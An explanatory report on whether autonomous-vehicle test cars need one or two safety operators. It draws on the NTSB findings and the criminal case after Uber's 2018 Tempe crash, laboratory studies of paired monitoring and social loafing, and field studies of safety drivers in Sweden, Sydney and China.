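The NTSB criticised the cut to one operator in two findings. It accepted that the tablet had simplified the work, but found that removing the second person "increased the task demands on the sole operator" and took away a safety redundancy that would have reduced the risk of testing. It also found that Uber rarely used its cameras to check on operators, and that the cut made the effects of this poor oversight worse.

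Elsewhere in the report, the NTSB reverses the last point, saying that poor oversight worsened the effects of removing the second person. Both statements are reasonable, since the video was the only check on an operator who worked alone. The NTSB also found that Uber's later return to two-person crews, together with a new attention camera, "begins to address" the problem.

The NTSB voted 3–0 that the probable cause, its formal statement of why the crash happened, was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019). The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient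 oversight of testing. The NTSB found that working alone made testing more dangerous, but it did not list crew size as a cause or contributing factor in this crash, although crew size is closely tied to the oversight of operators.

The findings on crew size also rest on reasoning rather than on a comparison of crews. The point about task demands barely applies to this trip, because Vasquez had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes. The point about redundancy is stronger, but it treats the tagger as a second lookout, a duty Uber had not formally assigned before the crash.

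In a separate statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg went further, accusing Uber's managers of automation complacency too. He wrote that they dropped the second person because "everything was going so well", although their cars needed so many interventions that they had little reason to think so.

Others think the NTSB was too hard on Vasquez. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, argues that the agency's analysis correctly described an inevitable loss of vigilance after dozens of routine laps, but then inexplicably named her as the cause. He also dislikes the term "automation complacency" because it places the fault in the operator's mind. If he is right, replacing Vasquez with another lone operator on the same loop would have reduced the danger very little.

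Green's argument applies better to an operator whose mind wanders than to one who streams a television show. People can't stay vigilant for hours just by trying, but Vasquez could have chosen not to start the stream. Even so, a company that employs hundreds of operators should expect some to make bad decisions.

### The criminal case

Prosecutors in Arizona announced in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for the crash. On 15 September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal.

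Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, before the case went to trial, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated felony", which the court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

The lawyers argued about crew size at the sentencing. NHPR reports that Vasquez's attorney, Albert Jaynes Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation because, he argued, Uber shared the blame. He said Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. However, Uber had given its lone operators several jobs, including tagging events.

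Because the operator pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether Uber should have put a second person in the car. Rachel Mitchell, the county attorney, said the sentence was appropriate given the mitigating and aggravating factors, but did not name them.

### How much can one crash prove?

Any one of several changes would probably have prevented the crash. Uber later reran the sensor data through its September 2018 software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Volvo's emergency braking would probably have prevented the crash too. A second person might also have prevented it, but that does not make crew size more important than the other missing safeguards.

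One crash also can't give a useful estimate of how often lone operators fail. If fatal crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, observing one gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.025 to 5.6 for the expected number over the same distance, and the top of that range is about 220 times the bottom.

The lack of fatal crashes among Uber's two-person crews is weak evidence that they were safer than lone operators. Uber had driven only about a million autonomous miles when it began to phase out two-person crews, and it drove at least another million by March 2018, so lone operators probably drove around half or more of the total. Even if crew size made no difference to safety, there would have been roughly an even chance that the only fatal crash would involve a lone operator.

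## Do two people monitoring together catch more than one?

Pairs often catch more than one person does, but the gain is smaller than you would expect from simple arithmetic, and in several experiments it was too small to detect. Uber's record is too limited to compare one-person and two-person crews, so the best evidence comes from laboratories, where psychologists have compared pairs with individuals since the early 1960s. A second watcher seems to help most when one person alone would miss a lot and when both people expect someone to check their individual work. The gain is probably smaller in a test car, because the tagger has other work to do and cannot brake.

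### The redundancy formula

The argument for a second watcher comes from engineering, where a spare component takes over when another fails. If each of two people misses a fraction q of events, and their misses are independent, the fraction that both miss is:

q × q = q²

Two people's misses are independent if one person's miss makes the other's no more likely. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the example of an inspector who finds 70 percent of faulty components. If their misses were independent, two such inspectors would find 91 percent between them, and three would find 97.3 percent.

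Two people in the same car are unlikely to be independent. A pedestrian in dark clothes is hard for both of them to see, and both have watched the car handle the last hundred pedestrians without trouble. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the fraction that both miss becomes:

q² + ρq(1 − q)

If each person misses 30 percent of events and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 19.5 percent of events, compared with 9 percent if their misses were independent. At a correlation of 1, the pair misses 30 percent, the same as one person alone.

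Having a partner can also make each person miss more often, because people may try less hard when they share a task (social loafing). Cymek mentions experiments in which people clapped more quietly, or pulled less hard on a rope, with others than alone. Loafing tends to be worse when nobody can tell who did what, when the partner is good at the job, and when both people do exactly the same thing.

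Monitoring an automated system often meets all three conditions. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) point out that one diligent person can usually do all the checking, so people who share the job may feel that their own effort makes no difference. But working with others can also make people try harder. People often do simple, familiar tasks better in front of others, and they sometimes make up for a partner who is doing badly.

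If misses are independent, two people can each loaf considerably and still catch more than one person would. The pair does worse only when each partner's miss rate rises above √q, where q is the miss rate of one person alone. Someone who misses 30 percent of events alone would have to miss 55 percent when paired before the pair lost its advantage. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who assumed that each new member makes everyone about 15 percent less reliable. Under that assumption, teams of two or three still beat a single person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

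### Pairs watching for rare signals

The early experiments used tasks much like Mackworth's clock, with no automation to trust. Bergum and Lehr (1962), in *Vigilance performance as a function of paired monitoring*, ran two of these experiments, each comparing 20 people working alone with 20 working in pairs. Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, evidently describe the same two experiments as part of a series of fourteen for the US Army, which used about 600 National Guard trainees in total.

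The trainees sat in soundproof booths, facing a circle of 20 red lamps that lit up one after another, about four a second. They had to press a button whenever a lamp failed to light, which happened 24 times an hour in one experiment and six times an hour in the other. The watch lasted 90 minutes without a break. Paired trainees shared a booth and could chat about anything except the lamps. Each was scored separately.

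Working in pairs did not significantly improve individual scores at either signal rate, and everyone got worse over time. But partners' scores were correlated, at 0.71 and 0.77. Bergum and Lehr ruled out cheating because they had listened in and examined the pattern of responses. They suspected that conversation or rivalry had made partners' scores similar.

If partners become alike, pairing reduces misses by less than the formula predicts. Suppose that in half of all pairs each person misses 10 percent of signals, and in the other half each person misses 50 percent. The average person misses 30 percent, so the formula predicts that a pair will miss 9 percent. But the careful pairs would miss 1 percent and the careless pairs 25 percent, an average of 13 percent. Each correlation came from only ten pairs, however, so the true correlations could be much lower.

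In another of the army experiments, some pairs could also talk about the lamps. Their detection rate barely fell over the full 90 minutes, while people working alone were detecting fewer signals by the second half hour and did not recover. This is the most encouraging early result for test cars, because a tagger can also call out a hazard. But Bergum and Lehr gave these pairs a joint score, which counts a signal if either person catches it. A joint score would be higher even if neither partner paid more attention than someone working alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the talking helped.

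Supervision reduced errors more than working in pairs did. A lieutenant colonel or master sergeant visited some trainees about four times during a 135-minute watch and pointed out any signals they had missed. Bergum and Lehr calculated that these supervised trainees made 36 percent as many errors as people working alone, while paired trainees made 69 percent as many. The two figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough. Still, a tagger is more like a partner than a supervisor, because taggers have about the same rank as operators and often swap jobs with them.

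Rest breaks also helped. Trainees who worked alone but left the booth for ten minutes after each half hour detected almost as many signals at the end as at the start. Adding a partner to the breaks did not significantly improve detection further. In the last experiment, some pairs took their breaks in turn, so that one person was always watching, and they also did well. A company with two people in the car could have them take turns instead of watching together, provided the car stopped for them to change seats.

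In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a 1989 experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. This fits Sagan's assumption that people become less reliable when they work in a team.

In a 1996 experiment, *Multiple Monitors and Knowledge of Results in Vigilance*, participants watched for signals alone or in pairs, and some received feedback on their correct detections, misses or false alarms. Detection declined over time, an effect called the vigilance decrement, even in pairs that received feedback. A second person may therefore raise the number of signals a crew catches without stopping the decline over a shift.

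Having another person present helped modestly in a study of 100 people by Claypoole and Szalma (2018), *Independent Coactors May Improve Performance And Lower Workload*. Participants who kept a 24-minute watch beside someone working independently made fewer false alarms than those who kept watch alone. They also found the work less demanding, though no less stressful. In a test car, a false alarm means an unnecessary takeover, which usually matters much less than a missed hazard.

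### Pairs watching automation

People who watch automation can also become complacent, and a partner who trusts the same automation may be no help. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared 48 two-person crews with 48 students working alone on a simulated flight. The pilot kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. A computer aid announced all but six of these events.

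In the two-person crews, both students were responsible for monitoring, but only the pilot could press the buttons. The co-pilot also worked on 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. Uber divided the work between operator and tagger in much the same way, except that the tagger worked on a laptop instead of doing arithmetic.

Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and crews did no better than individuals. If two people with that miss rate had watched independently, only about 0.6 events would have been missed by both. The standard error of the difference between crews and individuals was about 0.4 events, so the study would almost certainly have detected a drop from 1.85 to 0.6.

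The events were easy to notice. In a separate experiment with the same task, Skitka found that people without the computer aid missed an average of 0.18 of six such events, while people with it missed 2.44. The pilot and co-pilot probably missed the same events because both were relying on the aid to announce them. Loafing may have contributed, but the experiment did not record how closely each person was monitoring. Teaching participants about over-reliance on automation didn't help them notice unannounced events either, although it made them less likely to follow the aid's wrong instructions.

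A parallel study with professional pilots tested only two-person crews, so it could not show whether the second pilot made a difference.

Berlin researchers Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel later measured each person's checking directly in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013). They had 46 people run a simulated chemical plant. Those who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same automated process checked it less than those who worked alone, and were more likely to miss surprise failures. The effect was smaller when participants expected feedback on their own monitoring.

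Cymek and colleagues used a similar task in 2016 to test whether a pair as a whole still did better than one person. Their 36 participants did sums to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to change coolant, and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. The system made 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes, and participants had to click on two readings to check one fully. The automation never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how often people checked rather than how many failures they caught.

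Some participants worked alone. The others met a partner, who then sat behind a partition. The experimenters told the partners not to talk to each other and said that only the team's result would count. People working alone fully checked 112.28 diagnoses on average, and people in pairs checked 84.56 each. In each pair, at least one partner checked an average of 125.00 diagnoses, which was not significantly different from the average for people working alone. Cymek and colleagues concluded that working in pairs had not made the system more reliable.

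In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) followed this with two experiments that compared people working alone with two kinds of pairs. In pairs that expected only the team to be evaluated, each person found 25 percent fewer automation failures than someone working alone, and the pair as a whole did no better than one person. In pairs whose members expected individual feedback after the experiment, each person monitored about as well as someone working alone, and the pair did better than one person. A company could create the same expectation with cameras, provided someone reviewed the footage.

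### How much of the gain did loafing remove?

The 2016 figures can be put through the redundancy formula. A person working alone checked 78.0 percent of the diagnoses and left 22.0 percent unchecked. Two such people, working independently, would have checked:

144 × (1 − 0.220²) ≈ 137

In pairs, each person left 41.3 percent unchecked. Two people who check that little, and whose gaps are independent, would cover:

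144 × (1 − 0.413²) ≈ 119

| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 112 |
| Each member of a pair | 85 |
| Pair, expected without loafing | 137 |
| Pair, expected with the observed loafing | 119 |
| Pair, observed | 125 |

The pairs gained about 13 checks out of a possible 25, so loafing removed about half of the benefit. They did slightly better than the formula predicts for two people who loaf, which means their gaps overlapped less than expected. With so few pairs, that may have been luck.

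The gain looks more important when measured by the number of diagnoses nobody checked, which fell 40 percent, from 32 for one person alone to 19 for a pair. If real, a reduction of that size would be well worth having where an unchecked failure could kill someone.

The experiment was too small to show whether pairs check more often than individuals. The p-value was 0.18, which means that if pairs and individuals really checked equally often, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 18 percent of the time. That is weak evidence of a gain, but it isn't evidence that there was none. The reported statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 6 checks to a gain of 31, which includes both zero and the full gain of 25 that the formula predicts if neither person loafs.

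The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the published test seems to count each pair twice. A pair produces only one joint score, but the test has as many degrees of freedom as the test on individual scores. By a rough calculation, an experiment would need about 75 individuals and 75 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 13 checks.

The evidence for loafing itself is better. The fall from 112 checks to 85 was statistically significant, and it matches what the Berlin group found in other experiments. Another concern is that people in pairs checked slightly less as the session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more. Most of the pairs' advantage came in about the first eight minutes. Nobody knows whether this trend would continue through an operator's shift, which lasts many hours.

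### When loafing cancels the gain

A fall of 25 percent in what each person finds does not always make a second person useless. It depends on how good one person is alone. If someone working alone finds a fraction p of events, and each member of a pair finds 0.75p, the pair's advantage disappears when:

1 − (1 − 0.75p)² = p

The solution is p ≈ 0.89. The pair still finds more than a person working alone if p is below this value, but less if p is above it.

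| Found by one person alone | Found by a pair without loafing | Found by a pair if each person finds 25 percent less |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 51% |
| 60% | 84% | 70% |
| 80% | 96% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% | 89% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 92% |

This may explain why some experiments find a clear advantage for pairs and others don't. In the early Berlin experiments, people working alone checked nearly everything, so pairs had little room to do better. Cymek later tried a much harder task. Sixty people searched 320 blurry images, made to resemble mammograms, for a letter E among similar-looking Fs. One image in ten contained an E, and participants had to sharpen each image bit by bit with the mouse.

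Some participants worked alone, while others worked in pairs, where the second person searched after the first but couldn't see the first person's marks. People working alone found 39.8 percent of the targets. The formula predicts 64.9 percent for two of them, and the pairs found 70.9 percent. Each partner found slightly more than people working alone, so neither loafed, and this difference is enough to explain why the pairs found more than the formula predicts. The pairs also raised about twice as many false alarms, although these were rare.

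In Cymek's second experiment, the person searching second could see marks that supposedly came from the partner but were placed by a script. The script marked every target for the first three-quarters of the task, then left the remaining nine unmarked. People who saw the marks spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for those searching first. Pairs still found about six of the last nine targets, while people working alone found about three.

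These participants had only one task. In earlier experiments with several tasks at once, people who could see a reliable partner's results did considerably less checking themselves. Cymek suggests that people may loaf more when they are busy, and that double-checking works best when there is no competing work, but a tagger with a laptop has plenty of it.

Other research on visual search is mixed. According to *Labor division in collaborative visual search*, two people find a target faster than one even without a plan, and faster still if they divide the area. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues had people search for rare targets in pairs, detection did not increase. A pedestrian about to step in front of a test car is a rare target, so the second result may be more relevant.

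*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023), a review of safety checks in industry, found nine studies outside healthcare, none of which showed two people detecting errors better than one. This is a reason to doubt that a second person helps, but if most of the studies were small, each could have missed a moderate gain. Three of the nine used chemical manufacturing tasks, as the Berlin experiments did, so the review may not be independent of them.

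### From the laboratory to the car

Most of these experiments credit a pair as soon as either person notices something. *Team Size and Decision Rule in the Performance of Simulated Monitoring Teams* combined individuals' records into imaginary teams of two to five and scored them under different rules. Teams caught the most signals when any one member's response was enough, and had no false alarms when every member had to respond. In a test car, a tagger's response is not enough, because the operator still has to act on it in time.

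If the operator misses a fraction q of hazards, the tagger notices a fraction t of those, and a fraction w of the tagger's warnings come in time, the crew fails on this fraction of hazards:

q × (1 − tw)

Suppose the operator misses 20 percent of hazards, the tagger notices half of those between glances at the laptop, and half of the tagger's warnings come early enough. The crew then fails on 15 percent of hazards, compared with 4 percent under the redundancy formula. In Tempe, a colleague would have had to shout more than three seconds before impact for the car to stop in time, so it may be too optimistic to assume that half of the warnings come early enough.

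A crew like this is also more sensitive to loafing by the operator. In the example, the crew loses its advantage if having a colleague raises the operator's miss rate from 20 to 27 percent. In the 2016 experiment, the share of diagnoses that each person left unchecked almost doubled. If operators relaxed that much, a two-person crew would be more dangerous than a single operator, unless the tagger was much more useful than the example assumes.

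There are good reasons to expect operators to loaf less than students in a laboratory. A missed hazard can kill someone, and people loaf more on tasks they consider unimportant. The operator is also clearly responsible for the driving, whereas the Berlin experimenters told most of their pairs that only the team's result mattered. But operators rarely see consequences from a lapse, and they watch for far longer than any of these participants did.

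The tagger may be more likely than the operator to stop watching. Logging is the tagger's own job, and an unfinished log is easy to trace to them, while a hazard they fail to call out may go unnoticed.

The Berlin participants also couldn't see or speak to each other, while an operator and a tagger in a car can do both. Bergum and Lehr's talkative pairs did well. But McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people look for misrouted trains in pairs, and those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. People who discuss a judgement may talk each other into the same mistake. Noticing that a lamp has failed to light requires little judgement, so calling it out is mostly helpful. Many road hazards fall between these two tasks, because the crew has to judge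 whether the car will react.

A crew could also divide the view, with the operator watching the lane ahead and the tagger watching the pavements, as some of Uber's taggers apparently did on their own initiative. The tagger's contribution would then differ from the operator's, which should reduce loafing, and research on visual search suggests that detection would be faster. But only one person would be watching each part of the road, so nobody would catch what that person missed.

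The experiments provide very little evidence about deliberate distraction, because none tested whether a partner would keep participants from using a phone during hours of boredom. In Tempe, a colleague would probably have helped most by keeping the operator off the phone. A second person could therefore prevent crashes on the road even if they did little to improve detection in the laboratory.

An operator working alone may also make less than a full effort, because they still share the job with the automated driving system. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 people inspect images of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had supposedly checked them. The robot appeared to mark almost every defect but missed five near the end. People who followed the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered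 nearly all of each board, so the people working with the robot apparently looked at some defects without noticing them.

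## What have studies inside automated vehicles found about operators alone and in company?

People who supervise automation alone often fail to look where they should, even when they feel alert and know that someone is recording their eyes. A companion sometimes helps the person at the wheel stay awake but can also distract them, for example by playing chess with them. It seems unknown which effect is stronger in a test car, because no published field study, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to compare one-person and two-person crews directly. The nearest evidence comes from drivers with passengers in a British simulator, shuttle operators in Sweden, people acting as safety drivers in Sydney, and interviews with safety drivers in China.

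### Drivers with a passenger beside them

*How Will Drivers and Passengers Interact in Future Automated Vehicles?* (Large, Harvey and Burnett, 2024) reports an experiment at the University of Nottingham for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity. Seventeen drivers used a simulator, each with a front-seat passenger they already knew. Eight pairs were partners, six were friends and three were colleagues.

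Each pair made three trips of 20 to 30 minutes. On the motorway the simulated car drove itself, and the driver could do something else but had to be ready to take over (Level 3 automation). To leave at the right exit, the driver had to ask for control by voice, and the car handed over after a ten-second countdown. On the third trip, heavy rain disrupted the car's sensors after about 11 minutes, and the driver had to take over unexpectedly.

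Passengers helped by reading road signs, looking out for the exit, discussing when to take over and keeping the driver awake. "Even though I can sleep, you can't!" one told the driver. But another passenger agreed that the driver could sleep, and some pairs took turns to rest while the other person watched. Taking turns would be risky in a test car, because the tagger has no pedals and couldn't brake for a hazard while the operator rested.

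Passengers also gave drivers something more interesting to do than watch the road. Pairs watched films, played cards and solved crosswords together. *Two For The Road*, a journal article by Large, Harvey and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that five of the 17 drivers missed their exit on the first trip. Two asked for control too late, and three never asked. A pair playing chess missed it even though both players glanced at the road between moves. The worry in the laboratory experiments on paired monitoring was that each person would try less hard, whereas in this experiment the companion was part of the distraction.

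The experiment had no control group of solo drivers, so it cannot show how many of these drivers would have missed the exit alone. In an earlier study by the Nottingham team, 49 drivers each made five trips by themselves. But the simulator's software and set-up changed between the studies, which Large and colleagues say rules out a statistical comparison.

About 82 percent of the solo drivers used a smartphone at some point, compared with 65 percent of the drivers with passengers. This gap could easily be chance, since one group had only 17 drivers, and the solo drivers also had more trips in which to use a phone. Time spent looking at the road would be a better measure, but it is available only for the solo drivers, who looked at the road almost a third of the time on their first day and less than a fifth on their last. The pairs did not wear eye-tracking glasses, partly to protect their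 privacy.

The RAC Foundation said in *A passenger could improve safety for drivers in semi-autonomous cars* (2024) that a passenger can improve drivers' focus on the road. That may be true, but the experiment can't show it because every driver had a passenger. Nine of the 17 drivers thought their passenger had made little or no difference to what they did.

### What happened when the driver took over

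Drivers generally controlled the car poorly in the ten seconds after they took over, despite their passengers' help. They held a steady position for about three seconds, and then some strayed as much as 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. The side of the car began to cross the line at 0.85 metres.

Large and colleagues suspect that some drivers were working the wheel and pedals to show their passenger that they were now in charge. Solo drivers in the team's earlier study also swerved, but their driving did not worsen in the same way after the first few seconds, which gives the idea some support. However, the steady start may have had little to do with the drivers, because the automation left the car in the middle of its lane and they first touched a control 2.1 seconds later on average. One driver found the simulator's controls much more sensitive than those of an ordinary car, and noticed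 that the car wobbled less if the wheel stayed still.

The transcripts of the emergency takeover are more useful for thinking about a tagger. At least three drivers had to hand a phone to their passenger before they could drive. One of those passengers had earlier objected to the driver using a phone at all, so a companion's disapproval does not always keep a driver off the phone.

When the rain began, the same passenger shouted repeatedly for the windscreen wipers and then, as a good tagger would, called for the driver to take control before the car issued a takeover request. But when the driver had taken over and was already accelerating, the passenger kept urging them to accelerate and cried that they were about to be hit. Some of a colleague's warnings may therefore distract the operator at a critical moment. Training could help, and Large and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to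 teach young drivers' passengers the teamwork methods that airline crews use.

The experiment is a reasonable guide to what two untrained people do when a car leaves them with nothing to do, but a poor one to the behaviour of a professional crew, whose rules forbid films and card games and require the operator to watch the road throughout. Many pairs talked, and this is the finding most likely to apply to professional crews. They sat facing forward and kept returning to the traffic, the road signs and the behaviour of their own car. This fits what the former Uber operator said about taggers giving him some stimulation on a monotonous job.

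Research on ordinary driving gives some support to the idea that a companion deters bad behaviour. Large and colleagues cite one study in which drivers used hand-held phones less when they had a passenger, and roadside observations of more than 1,000 vehicles in which drivers with passengers committed fewer traffic violations. They also cite a crash study by Vollrath and colleagues, which found that passengers had a protective effect, though a smaller one for young drivers and at night. The same researchers warn that passengers often miss signs and hazards. People may also drive differently, or at different times, when they carry passengers, so the companion may not be the whole cause. Still, this evidence suggests that a second person is more useful for discouraging phone use than for spotting a pedestrian, especially after dark.

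### Shuttle operators over a shift

Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, studied professional operators who work without a colleague on small automated buses in Linköping, Sweden. Eight operators run the buses on a 3.7-kilometre route at about 13 kilometres an hour. Each operator stays ready to take over and also looks after the passengers.

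In May 2021 the researchers monitored the operators during the first and last hours of one afternoon shift. The operators rated their sleepiness every five minutes on a nine-point scale, from extremely alert to fighting sleep. Electrodes recorded their heart rate and blinks, because sleepiness slows the heart and lengthens blinks. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked. In autumn 2023 the researchers followed the operators for 62 days, using wrist-worn sleep trackers and ratings before and after each shift.

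Within each measured hour, sleepiness rose by about one point and heart rate fell by about five beats a minute. The operators' sleepiness ratings were not significantly higher in the last hour of the shift than in the first, although their blinks were slightly longer. Since they had a break between the two sessions, these results suggest that the time since the last break matters more than the time since the shift began, as it did for Mackworth's clock-watchers. But the study followed only eight people for one shift each, so it could have missed a moderate build-up of fatigue.

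The results for gaze are more worrying. The researchers chose six places on the route, such as junctions and bus stops, and decided in advance which directions an operator needed to check at each. On average, operators missed 21 percent of the required checks to the left, 38 percent of those to the right and 58 percent of those behind.

The operators spread their glances in almost the same way in the first hour as in the last, so growing tiredness is unlikely to explain the skipped checks. The shuttles had been running for more than a year, and the operators may have learned to rely on them, which would be automation complacency rather than a vigilance decrement. However, eye-tracking glasses can't record what someone notices in peripheral vision. We also don't know how often the same people skip these checks when they drive an ordinary bus, so the standard may be stricter than normal good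 driving.

Operators spent 5 percent of the time looking at a display of what the shuttle had detected and 3 percent looking at a phone, although they knew the glasses were recording them. Some of their work tasks were on the phone, and they used it mostly at one bus stop, so they seem to have chosen when to look at it. The display helped them foresee sudden braking, but it could not show them anything the shuttle had failed to detect. Uber's operators were also tempted to look at a display when the company moved the tagger's display to the centre console.

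In the two-month study, operators slept less than six hours before 27 percent of their shifts, yet they rated themselves as sleepy in only about 1 percent. These ratings are not very reassuring, because in the earlier gaze results, people in nearly the same group felt fairly alert while skipping more than half of the backward checks. A company that only asks its operators whether they are tired would miss this kind of inattention.

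Ahlström and colleagues call their results a best case. The employer had picked healthy, dedicated bus drivers and let them take short breaks as needed. The drivers also spent 40 percent of their working days driving an ordinary bus or tram. In a review of earlier evidence, *Potential challenges facing persons-in-charge of automated buses* (2019), Calvert, Parkin and colleagues suggest periods of manual driving to keep supervisors engaged, and warn that driving skills may fade without practice. Even in Linköping, shuttles sometimes ran red lights or hit obstacles hard enough to dislodge sensors, although not during the close measurements. At 45 miles an hour, a test car travels more than five times as far as one of these shuttles during the same glance away.

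The study is good evidence of how one professional operator behaves on a familiar route. It can't show whether a colleague would have made the missing checks, or prompted the operator to make them.

### Attention lap by lap

Attention may fall long before a shift ends. In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023) had seven people act as safety drivers on repeated laps of a city route in Sydney, 25 laps in all.

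The researchers inferred attention from the direction of each person's head, which software estimated from infrared video of the face. The car's outward cameras and laser scanners located vehicles and pedestrians up to 15 metres ahead and 10 metres to either side. The software counted an object as observed if the head pointed at it, and gave half as much weight to objects in a narrow band at the edge of the person's view. A clustering program, which groups similar cases, then sorted the laps into "regular" and "low" attention based on the shares of vehicles and pedestrians observed. The analysis concentrated on a busy T-junction.

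All seven people had regular attention on their first lap. Their attention stayed regular for two of them, varied between regular and low for four, and dropped to low and stayed there for one.

| Lap | Regular attention | Low attention |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7 people | None |
| Second | 3 people | 4 people |
| Third | 4 people | 3 people |
| Fourth to seventh (one person only) | 1 lap | 3 laps |

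The drop came between the first and second laps, with no sign of a further drop on the third. If each person's regular and low laps had come in random order, all seven people would have started with a regular lap only about 3 percent of the time. So people probably did turn their heads towards fewer of the things around them after the first lap.

It is harder to say whether they were less attentive. Gerling Konrad and colleagues suggest that the participants had gained confidence in the vehicle, but the participants had also become familiar with the junction, and people who know where to look may need to turn their heads less. The camera did not follow eye movements, and the software counted parked cars as objects to observe. The clustering program would also have divided the laps into two groups even if everyone had paid excellent attention, so "low" means only lower than on other laps.

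With those cautions, the result suggests that companies that check operators by sending a supervisor along for one lap may see the operators' best behaviour. The Tempe operator had driven her loop far more often than anyone in this experiment drove theirs. The Sydney researchers did not compare laps with and without a companion, so their results don't show whether a tagger would have prevented the drop.

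### What safety drivers in China say

Working safety drivers describe almost the opposite experience. Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 of them, from eight Chinese companies, between March and July 2022 for *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023). The drivers had between six months and five and a half years of experience. Their main task was to judge when the car was about to get into trouble and take over before it did. Some also recorded data, helped with debugging or maintained the hardware.

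Twenty-four of the 26 said supervising the car took much more attention than driving it themselves. Few reported that their attention fell, even over long periods, and some said it improved. But they found the work tiring, and one called it "very brain-intensive".

Their working conditions may explain part of this. They usually drove for no more than an hour at a time, far less than Uber allowed before the Tempe crash. They also worked on busy city streets, in cars that could behave strangely after a software update, and operators who are often frightened by their car are unlikely to become complacent. One driver recalled having to pay very close attention after an update because even the engineers didn't know what was wrong.

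The drivers also had reasons to give a flattering account of themselves. Eight said that their companies would punish or even dismiss them for accidents, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that some may not have wanted to admit to neglecting their duty. Others may have sincerely misjudged their own attention, since how alert the Swedish operators felt was a poor predictor of where they looked. The interviews are valuable evidence of what the job demands and how it feels, but they can't replace measuring attention.

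The companies tested with the driver either alone or accompanied by one or more engineers. Chu and colleagues did not compare the driver's attention in the two arrangements. The drivers' comments about engineers were more about learning and extra work than about safety. One driver said that the engineer was too busy to handle everything and had taught him some code so that he could help adjust the program. It isn't clear whether he did this while the car was moving. If he did, the engineer was adding to the operator's work, whereas Uber's taggers had reduced it.

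An engineer may also want to see how the software handles a difficult situation. Some companies already told their drivers not to take over too quickly, because an early takeover prevents them from seeing what the car would have done. An engineer in the next seat could add to that pressure, although no one described this in the interviews. The second person's role therefore matters when a company says it has two people in the car.

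### Why the direct comparison is still missing

Recent fieldwork has mostly addressed questions other than crew size. *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (2026) covers eight studies with 144 participants in automated shuttles and a modified Audi in Germany. The law required a safety operator on board, but the studies examined the riders' experience. Cosmin-Spanoche (2024), in *Developing safety metrics for human-system interaction in heavy-duty automated vehicles*, considers automated trucks with a safety driver and, in some cases, a second operator. Measures of how such a team works together could be useful for comparing crews.

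University researchers also struggle to find enough people. *Human Centered Non Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (2026) studied four men in a partly automated Toyota Prius on real roads. Each needed the university's permission and coverage under the car's insurance. Uber had hundreds of operators, so a developer of that size could run a far larger study than any of these without recruiting anyone.

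The Swedish results suggest how to design a study comparing one-person and two-person crews. Operators differed greatly in sleepiness, blinking and heart rate, and these differences could hide the effect of a colleague if a company assigned some people to work alone and others to work in pairs. It would be better to have each operator work both ways on the same route, in random order, and compare that person's results alone and with a colleague. The study should also run for many laps, because the Sydney drivers looked most attentive on their first lap.

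A developer that has used both crew sizes may already have much of the data needed to compare them. The Sydney method needs only a camera facing the operator and the car's record of nearby objects, so the developer could apply it to old footage. To separate real hazards from parked cars, the developer would have to add eye tracking and map data.

Besides measuring gaze, the company would need to count how many hazards or deliberately introduced faults each crew handled in time. An operator who chats with a tagger might look at fewer pedestrians but respond to more of them, because the tagger points them out.

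## How have other developers and regulators chosen between one person and two?

After the Tempe crash, most companies that described their test crews to reporters were using two people. Waymo used one, but only with hardware and software it had already validated. Governments mostly left the number to the companies, although in July 2018 Pennsylvania began to tie it to the car's speed. These choices rest on judgements about how mature the software is, how fast the car travels and how well the company knows the road. No developer or regulator appears to have based its rule on a comparison of one-person and two-person crews.

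### What companies told Jalopnik in March 2018

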